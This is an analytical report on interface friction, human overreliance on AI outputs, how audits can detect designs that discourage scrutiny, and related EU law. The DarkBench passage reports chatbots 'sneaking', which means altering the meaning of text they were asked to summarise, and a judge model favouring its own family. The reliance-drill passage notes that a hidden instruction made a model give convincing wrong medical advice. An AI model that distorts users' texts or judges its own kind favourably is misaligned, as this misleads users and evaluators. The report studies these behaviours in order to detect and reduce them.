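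Forcing functions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment in which three of them failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities in images, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer, with uncertain parts highlighted, or without a direct answer. These changes reduced overreliance but generally didn't make people better at telling when to follow the advice.

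### Questions about the AI's plan

A forcing function can also require users to answer questions about the output itself. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

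Participants who were asked about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed outputs, and those who were asked "what if" accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group that got no questions. Adding the "what if" question to the one about assumptions didn't help, although participants rated the combination as the most helpful. A company that chose a design by user ratings could therefore pick the wrong one.

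Ghosh and colleagues also ran an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. It exactly reversed the groups' order of accuracy. It also reversed which tasks people found harder, so the researchers may have mislabelled the outcome. If they did, the adjusted accuracy would be higher with questions about assumptions than with no questions.

### Highlighting what may be wrong

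Highlighting directs people's attention without making them do anything before they accept the output. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a field experiment at the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture business researchers wrote two company summaries, using as much of a ChatGPT draft as they liked. They had 70 hours and could consult any source. One group got a plain draft. Another got a draft with likely errors highlighted and omissions listed underneath. A third got the same highlights and list, plus highlights on text that was probably right.

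The group with the plain draft caught 17% of the omissions. The group with only errors and omissions marked caught 54%, and the group that also had correct text highlighted caught 48%. The last group also took 43% longer than the plain-draft group on the first summary and 61% longer on the second.

The extra time wasn't statistically significant when only errors and omissions were marked. But MIT Sloan Management Review doesn't report how much extra time there was or how many people took part, so the experiment could have been too small to detect a real delay.

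The tool was also partly hypothetical, because people helped to choose what to highlight. The experiment shows what good highlighting can do, but software may not be able to produce highlighting that good. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes mixed results for automatic highlighting. When people researched cars with a language model, highlighting words the model had given a low probability more than doubled their accuracy, especially where the model was wrong. The same method didn't help programmers, who worked faster and wrote better code when the tool instead highlighted the parts they would probably need to edit. In the experiment on medical questions described earlier, shading uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often.

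A tool can also draw attention to a fact without recommending an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Their decisions were unbiased without AI, but they chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men when a biased system recommended what to do. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the system used descriptive flags instead of recommendations. This change added no steps, but people might also pay less attention to a flag that was right.

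### Tools that help with checking

Microsoft researchers use the term "co-audit" for checking AI output with the help of a tool, which need not use AI itself. *Co-audit*, by Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, describes using generative AI as a cycle in which the user writes a prompt, gets a response and audits it, accepting it if it matches what they wanted. Many products help users write the prompt, but far fewer help with the audit. One that does is ChatProtect, which generates several answers to the same question, looks for contradictions between them, and lets the user inspect the sentences affected. Google's old double-check button did a similar job by comparing an answer with web pages.

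Gordon and colleagues offer a proposal and some design principles, but the best evidence comes from other studies. Passi and colleagues report that people found 50% more mistakes in AI-written summaries when the AI also critiqued its own work. In another experiment, people checked facts with an AI that gave the case for and against each claim. This improved their accuracy by about 20% where a one-sided explanation would have been wrong.

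Like selective hedging, a co-audit tool can be useful even if most of the claims it flags are true, because it narrows down what to check. But users may trust the claims it doesn't flag more than they would have without the tool.

### Six ways to slow down a chatbot

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six kinds of friction with 24 people. Each participant wrote eight short paragraphs on topics such as nuclear power: one with an ordinary chatbot, one alone and one with each kind of friction. They then rated how strongly they felt each paragraph was their own.

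| Design | Sense of ownership (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.00 |
| Answer visible only while the user holds down four keys | 3.00 |
| User drafts an answer before the chatbot replies | 3.04 |
| Answer visible for 15 seconds at a time, with copying disabled | 3.21 |
| One sentence per answer | 3.38 |
| Prompts of at least 20 words, with answers about half as long | 3.92 |
| Chatbot replies only with questions | 4.25 |
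| No chatbot | 4.71 |

All six designs increased people's workload. People took an average of 3.15 minutes to write a paragraph with the ordinary chatbot, 6.11 with the one that only asked questions and 6.56 with the one that required long prompts. Every design took longer on average than writing without AI, so there is little reason to use the chatbot unless it improves the writing.

People's recall of their own paragraphs averaged 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the ordinary chatbot, and about 0.78 with the one that only asked questions. Drafting an answer first didn't significantly improve recall, perhaps because the chatbot then supplied finished text that people could adopt. Only the one-sentence and question-only designs made people significantly better at recognising their own sentences.

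These results don't show that friction helps people catch errors. The topics called for opinions, and Chen and Gero didn't measure whether participants noticed false claims. Someone can also feel that a paragraph is their own and remember it well even when it contains a mistake.

Limits on copying may even make checking harder, because one way to check a claim is to copy a phrase and search for it. The four-key design occupied both hands, so people couldn't easily select text, and one participant couldn't scroll through the answer properly. A company that wants to discourage copying without reading should at least leave users a quick way to search for a sentence.

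### Assistants that ask instead of telling

A chatbot that asks questions might also teach people to judge information for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) studied this at the MIT Media Lab with 67 people who completed three sessions over a month. In each session, participants judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake. They discussed these items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, then judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without the chatbot.

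The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items participants discussed with it. But on new items, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the drop came from fake items that they took to be real.

This doesn't establish that the chatbot damaged anyone's judgement, because no group did the same sessions without AI, and boredom or tiredness may explain the drop. Accuracy at the start of each session, before participants used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with the chatbot and returned to 60% without it, so people learned little but didn't get worse.

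The gain with the chatbot isn't evidence of better checking either. Rani and colleagues had already removed the six items their system got wrong, so following the chatbot was nearly always a good strategy.

Danry told MIT News, for *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, that AIs that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" are better at helping people learn. The evidence is a correlation. Participants whose chats included more guiding questions were better at spotting fakes alone afterwards (r = 0.29), but the researchers tested many conversational strategies, and one or two would probably have reached this level by chance. Guiding questions were more strongly correlated with accuracy before the chats (r = 0.46), perhaps because participants had learned from earlier sessions or because those already good at the task had chats with more questions.

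People tended to do worse alone afterwards when the chatbot had asked about their confidence (r = −0.42), and worse during the chat when it played devil's advocate (r = −0.56). The study is a reason to randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks or one that tells, then test both groups without it, but it doesn't show which group would do better.

### The case against friction

Even friction that catches errors may not be worth the time it takes and the annoyance it causes. One of Chen and Gero's participants said that having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words" was a bad trade. Another had already decided what to argue and wanted supporting facts, but the question-only chatbot kept asking questions.

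People also learn to get past friction without thinking. To meet the 20-word minimum, one participant added strings of repeated letters to their prompts, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier answers. Most of these experiments are too short to show how habits develop. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes, and Chen and Gero's took about an hour. Approval fatigue among users of coding agents suggests that people could check less carefully over longer periods.

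The people who most need friction may be the least willing to accept it. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers who used AI to generate ideas, one participant who copied the AI's output word for word when there was no friction rejected friction outright.

In an experiment, people can't switch to another product. Buçinca and colleagues expect that users may resist forcing functions, but they didn't measure this. Suppose a chatbot gives 50 wrong answers in every 1,000, and a forcing function cuts the share of these that users accept from 64% to 48%, as in the meal experiment. Users would then accept 24 wrong answers per 1,000 instead of 32. Users who switched to a rival that is wrong twice as often and has no forcing function would accept 64. If more than a fifth of users switched, users would accept more wrong answers in total than they would without the forcing function.

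Friction can also make people reject correct outputs. In the meal experiment, forcing functions made people about 19 points more likely to pick the right ingredient when the AI was wrong but, by the estimates above, about 5 points less likely when it was right. If these effects held at other error rates, forcing functions would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. At an error rate of 5%, they would prevent about 10 mistakes per 1,000 decisions and cause about 48. Forcing functions could still be worthwhile at that rate if following wrong advice did more than five times as much harm as rejecting correct advice.

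### Making checking cheaper first

Defenders of friction can accept most of this and reply that companies should use friction selectively, first making outputs easier to check and then making them harder to accept only where errors are common or serious.

The tenant's question about a deposit shows why the order matters. If the chatbot disabled its copy button until the tenant had spent three minutes checking the deadline, each question would cost the tenant £1.70 in time and missed errors, compared with £1.00 without checking. With a link to the exact passage, the tenant would catch the same errors at a total cost of £0.45.

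Even when an output is easy to check, people may not check it if someone else bears the loss from an error. The recruiter in the earlier example would skip even a 30-second check of an applicant's score, because nearly all of the benefit would go to the applicant. The employer therefore has a good reason to make recruiters record their own view before they see the score, even if recruiters dislike the requirement.

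There is fairly good evidence that making checking easier helps, although most of it comes from short experiments. The earlier experiments with mazes and news articles support this, as does the Accenture experiment, where marking only likely errors and omissions helped people catch many more omissions without clearly taking them longer. But many people don't make even an easy check, such as opening a source that the answer links to.

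There is much less evidence for using friction selectively. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, but they haven't tested this. Choosing those cases would require a good estimate of when the AI is wrong, which current models often can't give. Choosing cases by their stakes is easier. For example, a coding agent can ask for approval only before actions it can't undo.

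Friction can also affect behaviour outside the cases a designer chose. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), people answering questions on several topics had to click an extra button to see a language model's help on some of those topics. The button could also remind them how their own expertise compared with the model's. They asked for help less often on those topics, with little effect on their accuracy, but their use of the model also changed on topics without the button. A hospital that added a forcing function for dangerous drugs would need to measure whether doctors also checked other prescriptions differently.

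## How an audit could detect designs that discourage scrutiny

An auditor can easily measure whether rejecting an output takes longer than accepting it. To show that the design is a dark pattern, the auditor must also establish that people check less than they should, that the design is the reason, and that the provider benefits or could easily have done otherwise. No single method is enough to establish all of this, but an auditor can combine five methods.

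| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the steps and seconds needed to accept, check, reject and edit | How unequal the effort is | Whether people behave differently because of it |
| 2. Read usage logs | How fast people decide, and what they open, edit and override | Whether the outputs were right |
| 3. Seed known errors | What share of errors people catch | Why they miss the rest |
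| 4. Randomly assign people to the current design or an equal-effort one | How much difference the design makes | Whether anyone intended it |
| 5. Read design documents, staff targets and test metrics | What the provider knew and wanted | How large the effect is |

In this invented example, a city council uses an AI tool to recommend whether to grant parking permits to disabled people. Officials accept or reject each recommendation. All the figures are made up.

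### Counting steps and seconds

The auditor times experienced officials, because beginners would be slow at everything. Accepting a recommendation takes one click and 2 seconds. Rejecting one takes 70 seconds, 35 times as long, because the official has to fill in a form. Checking a recommendation against the applicant's medical evidence takes 90 seconds. Changing a permit's expiry date takes 110 seconds, because the official has to reject the recommendation and start a new case.

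Some of this time does not depend on the design. If a check takes 90 seconds and reading the doctor's letter takes 60 of them on any screen, the interface accounts for only the 30 seconds the official spends looking for the letter. The auditor should record reading time and search time separately, because the council can remove only the search time.

Governments already do similar counts, called sludge audits, to find needless friction in public services. Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, proposed the idea. In Australia, the NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Making government easier by eliminating 'sludge'* (2021) describes a version in which public servants work out how much time and money each step of a process takes, then rate the steps against criteria drawn from behavioural science. Changes to a scheme that gives away trees cut the time customers spent by 73%, a saving the unit valued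 at $213 per order. The OECD policy paper *Fixing frictions* draws good-practice principles from ten such case studies.

A sludge audit of the council's tool would probably find the 70-second form. But these audits are designed to find friction that keeps people from what they came to do, so an "accept" button that takes 2 seconds would look like a success. The NSW unit recognises that some friction is justified, and gives the example that nobody should be able to delete all the files on their computer in one click. By the same reasoning, an auditor of an AI tool has to ask whether accepting an output is too easy, as well as whether rejecting it is too hard.

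### Checking many products automatically

Timing people by hand works for one council but not for thousands of products. Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, automated part of the job for online shops. Their crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, looked for products on about 11,000 shopping sites, added them to the basket and went to the checkout. Software then grouped similar pieces of text from the pages, and the researchers looked through the groups for dark patterns. They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 of the sites (about 11%).

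One of the five characteristics they used to describe dark patterns was "asymmetric", meaning that a design puts unequal burdens on the choices it offers. That is close to effort asymmetry, but they applied it only to explicit choices on the screen, and checking an AI output often isn't one of those. The tenant who wanted to confirm a deadline had to leave the chatbot, and a crawler looking for lopsided buttons wouldn't detect that a link for checking it was missing.

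The crawler also read only text, so it would have missed a bright "accept" button beside a faint grey "edit" button. Mathur and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound. A newer crawler could compare colours and sizes and count the clicks on each path, but it would still need an account, and it couldn't reach tools like the council's, which aren't on the public web.

With chatbots, researchers can also automate tests of what the model writes. *DarkBench* tested 14 models with 660 prompts covering six categories of dark pattern, and three of those models judged all the answers. On average, the judges found a dark pattern in 48% of answers, ranging from 30% for the best model to 61% for the worst two. The most common was "sneaking", where a model changes the meaning of a text that the user asked it to summarise or rephrase. The judges found it in 79% of the relevant answers.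 Sneaking matters for scrutiny because a user can catch it only by comparing the two texts.

The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke dark patterns, so the 48% doesn't estimate how often people meet them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the judges may not have been neutral. When judging favouritism towards a company's own products, Google's Gemini was more lenient towards its own family of models than the other two judges were. For an audit of scrutiny, the main limit is that the test covers only text. The researchers couldn't systematically test the private system prompts that companies use in their chatbots, and a model with a perfect score could still be used with the council's 70-second form.

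### What usage logs can reveal

Suppose the council's logs show that half of all acceptances happen within 6 seconds, and that officials open the medical evidence in 11% of cases. Six seconds is too short to read a doctor's letter, so most officials are accepting recommendations without reading the evidence. Long times are harder to interpret, because an official who keeps a case open for ten minutes may be reading carefully or may have left the desk. Logs also don't record checks that people make on paper, by phone or in another program.

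More detailed logs might help. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses while 77 people used a chatbot to rank items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to include plausible errors, 11 in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice, and to defend them. Software split the recordings into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar windows. The researchers then compared these groups with how much each person's final work reflected the errors.

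In the travel task, people who overrelied more on the chatbot pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those who overrelied less pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. Those who overrelied less also tended to read the task closely first. In the ranking task, they read the chatbot's answer and then worked through the items alone, whereas the others went back to the chatbot for each item. In the summary task, they made small, precise edits, while the others moved large blocks of text.

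In the fifth pattern, nine people paused for a long time and then typed follow-up questions. This looks like checking, but they were in the group that overrelied more. One reported disagreeing with the chatbot and discussing the reasons with it, "and it convinced me". An auditor who counted pauses and challenges in the logs as scrutiny would have misclassified these people.

Part of the link between pasting and overreliance may also come from how the travel task scored overreliance. The score counted the errors left in a person's final plan, and someone who pastes more of the chatbot's text will carry over more errors even if they read it all. Liu and colleagues warn that time pressure, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same behaviour, and they didn't have enough data to build a model that predicts overreliance. These patterns can help an auditor decide where to look,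 but they can't show that a particular official failed to check the AI's output.

### Measures that need a first answer

Laboratory researchers usually measure reliance from people's answers. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, review the common measures. Agreement is the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's, but it includes people who would have given that answer anyway. Switch fraction is the share of cases in which people drop their first answer for the AI's. Weight of advice does the same for numbers:

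weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If an official would have given a permit for 12 months but gives one for 30 after the tool recommends 36, the official has moved 18 months towards a recommendation that was 24 months away. The weight of advice is therefore 18 ÷ 24, or 0.75.

The last two measures require users to answer before they see the AI's output, and most products never collect that first answer. An auditor could add that step, but answering first is a cognitive forcing function (a step that prompts people to think before accepting an AI's output), so adding it would change the behaviour the audit is meant to measure.

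Chatbots are also hard to audit because people rarely accept or reject a whole answer. They take a paragraph, change a sentence and ask again. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues propose measuring how much people edit a draft, how similar the final text is to it, how often they open sources, and how their reliance changes over a conversation. The editing measures can't show whether someone read a draft they left unchanged.

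Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measured text overlap with 47 people who wrote about a short story. They compared writing done with and without an AI suggestion on the screen to that same suggestion. The writing done without it gives a baseline, since two people writing about one story will share some words by chance. Seeing a fully written suggestion led people to write text more like it. But all the suggestions were accurate, so the study measured only how much people adopted. To find out whether people adopt text they should reject, an auditor needs outputs that are known to be wrong.

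### Seeding known errors

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations deliberately put mistakes into AI advice and see whether staff notice, much as companies send fake scam emails to their own employees. In the paper, a short hidden instruction was enough to make a model give a convincing wrong answer to a medical question that it usually got right. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used the same approach for dangerous commands.

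At the council, the auditor mixes 200 wrong recommendations with 1,800 that senior officials have confirmed are right. Officials using the current design reject 28 of the wrong ones, or 14%. Given the margin of error for a sample of 200, the true rate is probably between about 9% and 19%.

The figure depends heavily on which errors the auditor chooses, because everyone will catch a permit for an applicant who has died, while perhaps nobody will catch a date that is one day out. Hunter and colleagues suggest including mistakes of varying severity when there is no obvious threshold. Recommendations that the council later overturned on appeal would be a good source of the tool's real mistakes, although they over-represent those that somebody eventually noticed.

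An auditor also needs to know whether officials could have caught the errors. Hunter and colleagues count someone as over-reliant only if they follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. The auditor could therefore give the same 200 cases to other officials without the AI's recommendation. If those officials decide 160 correctly, the current screen is leading officials into many errors they could have avoided, but if they decide only 30 correctly, the problem is the evidence or the training.

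*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates two questions that are useful for an audit: whether the signs of a problem are accessible, observable and timely for the person overseeing the system, and whether that person can notice them. For example, if a doctor's letter reaches a council's system a day after the decision, changing the interface's buttons won't help.

### Comparing two designs at random

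The 70-second form may not be the reason the catch rate is only 14%. The officials may be overworked, or trust the tool too much. To measure the form's effect, the auditor builds a second version of the interface in which rejecting takes one click and 2 seconds, the same as accepting. The council later collects reasons for a random sample of acceptances and rejections. The recommendations, the evidence and the workload stay the same.

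The auditor randomly assigns 20 officials to each version. Each official handles 100 cases, ten of which contain a seeded error, so each version again has 200 errors. Officials catch 28 (14%) in the current design and 70 (35%) in the equal-effort one. The difference is 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 29.

That interval assumes the cases are independent, but they aren't, because one careful official may catch eight errors and a careless one none. If a tenth of the variation came from differences between officials, the interval would widen to about 10 to 32 points. The form would still clearly matter, but with four officials in each group, the auditor could conclude much less about its effect, however many cases the officials handled.

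Speeding up rejection isolates the effect of the form. The auditor could instead have equalised the effort by making officials spend 70 seconds on each acceptance, but that would test whether friction makes people think, and it could add up to 38 hours of work over 2,000 cases.

A real interface has dozens of features that an auditor could vary. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, offer a five-stage method for choosing among them. They point out that audits of AI systems usually vary a model's inputs and examine its outputs, ignoring the interface. In their method, the auditor asks who the users are and what state they are in, which features the interface has and how strongly each one pushes people towards an action, how this affects users, how the effect changes over time, and how often the system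 updates itself. This produces a list of hypotheses, which they recommend testing with online experiments and studies that follow people over time, though they didn't run any such tests themselves.

The stages about time draw attention to how a system learns from its users' behaviour, which a one-week experiment would miss. One of their examples is a video app that hides its "not interested" button, so the system treats passive watching as a sign that people liked the video. The council's tool could make the same mistake if it learns from officials' decisions. At a 14% catch rate, 86 of every 100 wrong recommendations would be recorded as accepted, and the tool would learn to make more of them.

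### When more rejections are no improvement

Officials using the equal-effort design caught two and a half times as many errors, but that alone doesn't show the design is better. An official who rejected 35% of recommendations at random would also catch about 35% of the errors. The auditor therefore also has to count the correct recommendations that officials rejected.

Signal detection theory, long used to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, combines the two counts. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. Suppose every recommendation looks suspicious to some degree. Wrong ones look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The official rejects anything above a certain level of suspicion.

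Two things then determine the results. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart the two groups are on average, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the official starts rejecting. If the groups follow bell curves with the same spread,

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct outputs rejected)

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For the current design, officials caught 14% of errors (z = −1.08) and rejected 2% of correct recommendations (z = −2.05), so d′ is 0.97. The table shows two results that the equal-effort design might have produced.

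| | Current design | Equal effort, result A | Equal effort, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 200 | 28 (14%) | 70 (35%) | 70 (35%) |
| Correct outputs rejected, out of 1,800 | 36 (2%) | 54 (3%) | 157 (8.7%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.97 | 1.50 | 0.97 |
| Criterion, in standard deviations above the average correct output | 2.05 | 1.88 | 1.36 |

In result A, officials have become better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, as one would expect if they now open the evidence more often because they can act on what they find. In result B, they reject recommendations more readily but are no better at telling which ones are wrong.

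The change could still be worthwhile under result B. If 1% of the tool's real recommendations are wrong, officials would catch 35 errors instead of 14 in every 10,000 recommendations under either result. Under A, they would also wrongly reject about 100 more correct recommendations, so the change is worthwhile if missing an error does at least five times as much harm as rejecting a correct recommendation. Under B, they would wrongly reject about 665 more, so missing an error would have to do more than 30 times as much harm. That may be the case when the error is a wrongly refused permit that leaves someone housebound.

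*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of AI tools often overlook how a design affects the amount of evidence people demand, because they report accuracy and how often people agree with the AI. Two designs can score the same on both measures and still differ in this effect, so that one produces more missed errors and the other more false alarms.

### How a 97% acceptance rate can be innocent

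Acceptance rates are the easiest figures to get and among the least informative. If 1% of recommendations were wrong, officials using the council's current design would accept about 98% of all recommendations, and those in result A would accept about 97%. The rates are almost identical, even though one group catches 14% of errors and the other 35%, because nearly all the recommendations are right and both groups accept nearly all of those. Officials who never made a mistake would accept 99%.

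People can even reach 97% by setting exactly the right threshold. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the standard result that the best criterion depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. In the council's case, an official should reject a recommendation when what they see is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a right one, where

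β = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a wrong rejection ÷ cost of a missed error)

If 1% of recommendations are wrong and missing an error is 18 times as bad as wrongly rejecting a recommendation, the best threshold, β, is 99 ÷ 18, or 5.5. The officials in result A use almost exactly this threshold, missing 65% of errors and accepting 97% of recommendations. Given how well they can tell right recommendations from wrong ones, they couldn't do better by being stricter or more lenient.

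They could do better if the errors were easier to see, so a bad screen is still a problem even when the threshold is well chosen. It also matters whose losses the formula counts. Like the recruiter, an official who weighs only their own losses will accept more than an applicant would want, and the 97% or 98% on the council's dashboard will look the same whether or not the applicant's losses were counted.

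### Looking for motive in documents

By this stage, the auditor knows that the form causes officials to miss errors. Whether the council or its supplier is to blame depends on what they knew and wanted, which no experiment on officials can show.

Design documents may explain why the form exists. If the council added it after a court asked for written reasons, that suggests a legitimate purpose, but it doesn't show that the form needs to take 70 seconds. Staff targets may show whether managers have to explain a high rejection rate but never a high acceptance rate. Managers in that position will pass the pressure on to their staff, as could happen with the Home Office's request to hear about "too many" rejections in IPIC. Contracts may show whether the supplier earns a bonus when officials accept more than 95% of its recommendations.

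The most useful documents for an audit may be the supplier's own test results. Companies often compare two versions of a screen and keep the one that scores higher on some measure. If that measure is the acceptance rate, the version with a longer rejection form will tend to win, and after enough rounds the product will discourage rejection although nobody intended it. A supplier can have a decent reason for using the acceptance rate. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Ziegler and colleagues in which the share of code suggestions programmers accepted was a better predictor of how productive they felt than other measures were.

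The auditor should therefore look at what the supplier did once it had evidence of harm. A message that reads "shorter form, more errors caught, but acceptance down 1 point, keeping the long form" would satisfy the third premise by itself. Failing to find such a message proves little, because people don't always write these things down, and a supplier that never tested for missed errors would have no results to discuss.

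### Getting access to a product that keeps changing

An outsider needs only an account to do the first step, but the other four mostly require the provider's help or a legal power to demand data. For consumer products, volunteers can install a browser extension that records what they do, as participants did in the study by Liu and colleagues. This doesn't require the company's help, but the extension records what volunteers read and type, which may include questions about their health or debts, and volunteers may not be typical users.

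A chatbot may have no single interface to audit. Companies show different versions to different users and change them often, so two auditors who open the same chatbot on the same day can see different buttons. An auditor should use several accounts, record the date, account type and version for each observation, and ask the provider for a list of the versions in use. If the audit includes an experiment comparing two versions, the provider has to keep both unchanged until it ends.

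A more realistic test takes longer. If each of the council's officials handles 20 cases a day, 2,000 cases per version take a week. But if one case in ten contains a seeded error, officials will see far more errors than usual, and they may grow suspicious and check more carefully. At a realistic rate of one in a hundred, the auditor would need 20,000 cases per version to include 200 errors, which would take ten weeks. By then, the supplier may have replaced the screen or the model behind it.

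Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the same trade-off between tests that are easy to run and tests that are informative. An auditor can quickly complete a checklist of items such as whether there is a stop button or whether staff know that they tend to trust AI too much. The council's tool would pass, since officials can reject any recommendation. Experiments show whether oversight works, but they need expert staff, and the results may not carry over to another setting. Langer and colleagues suggest using experiments where a checklist doesn't give a clear enough answer, and they leave open how often to repeat them after an update or a change of staff.

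The council could use stopwatch timings in place of the checklist. A ratio of 35 is a good reason to pay for an experiment, while a ratio of 1 would be a reason to look first at how hard the evidence is to find. The council could then repeat the full test only when the supplier changes the model or the screen, and test with a few seeded errors in between.

### Reviewers who know someone is watching

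The auditor can limit the extra care that officials take during a test by telling them that seeded errors will appear during the year without saying when. The auditor can then check the logs to see whether this worked. If officials normally accept a recommendation after 6 seconds but take 25 during the test, the catch rate overstates how many errors they catch in their usual work.

Officials' knowledge of the test distorts a comparison between two designs less, because both groups know about it. The comparison can still mislead, probably in the provider's favour. Officials who know about the test may fill in a 70-second form that they would normally avoid, so the gap between the designs would be smaller in the test than in real life.

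### Planting mistakes in real cases

The most realistic test puts errors into officials' everyday work without warning. It is also the most dangerous, because an official who misses a seeded error may refuse a permit to someone who needs it. Hunter and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between realism and risk. They would rely on live tests only where the organisation is confident it can stop the error before it does serious harm, and they would be more cautious when decisions are urgent or irreversible. In a hospital, a manager could time the tests to avoid emergencies, or doctors could be allowed to suspend them. For some systems, such as the command of nuclear weapons, they think tests are acceptable only in a separate training environment.

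The auditor can seed errors more safely by putting invented applicants in the queue, so that a missed error affects nobody, or by reusing closed cases with the names changed. If the errors have to be in real cases, the system can hold every decision for a day while the auditor corrects the ones officials missed. Applicants still wait longer, and officials spend time on fake cases that they could have spent on real ones.

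The tests can also harm staff. Hunter and colleagues warn that employees may become anxious if a trick could come at any moment, may overcorrect by rejecting good advice, or may switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They recommend explaining each test to staff afterwards. They suggest a warning at first and then a course for those who miss the errors, but add that widespread failures may mean the organisation should change how it makes decisions.

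An audit of a design should assess the screen rather than individual officials. If officials miss 86% of errors with one screen and 65% with another, sending them on a training course treats the screen's effect as their fault. It would also give them a reason to work out which cases are fake. The auditor can avoid both problems by reporting results for each version of the screen and keeping individual scores from managers.

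Seeding errors is hardest to justify in consumer chatbots. If a company gave the tenant a false deadline as a test, it could not stop the letter from going out. It could run the test with paid volunteers who know that some answers will be wrong, but knowing this makes them more careful than the tenant was. It could instead have experts grade a sample of real answers afterwards and look at what users did with the wrong ones. This avoids deceiving users, but if 1% of answers are wrong and each answer takes five minutes to grade, finding 200 errors would take about 1,670 hours.

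## What the law says about designs that favour acceptance

The main EU, UK and US laws on dark patterns and AI do not generally require rejecting an AI output to be as easy as accepting it. A design that makes accepting easier may still break the law if it manipulates consumers or leaves staff unable to override the system. Decisions made with such a design may also legally count as having no human involvement.

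### Which decisions EU consumer law protects

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries. Article 25, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make "free and informed decisions". That wording isn't limited to purchases, so it could cover a tenant's decision to send a deadline to a landlord.

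In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the DSA for breaches that included the misleading design of its blue checkmark. The checkmark suggested that X had verified an account's owner, but anyone could pay for one. Source links in AI answers could mislead people in a similar way if they often led to pages that didn't support the answer.

But Article 25 applies only to online platforms, as DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) explains. These services, such as social networks and marketplaces, make users' content available to the public. A chatbot's private reply doesn't fit that description, nor does software that an employer buys for its staff. Article 25 also excludes practices that EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection already covers, and lawyers disagree about how much it still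 applies to.

The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Article 25 doesn't apply to search engines, but by January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce "systemic risks" from its service, including risks to fundamental rights, elections and users' well-being.

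In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that this assessment could cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. A design that led millions of people to accept wrong health advice might well count as a systemic risk, but one that occasionally cost a tenant £50 probably would not. It is also unclear how far the duties extend to answers that ChatGPT writes without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system", which OpenAI would also have to assess.

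### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

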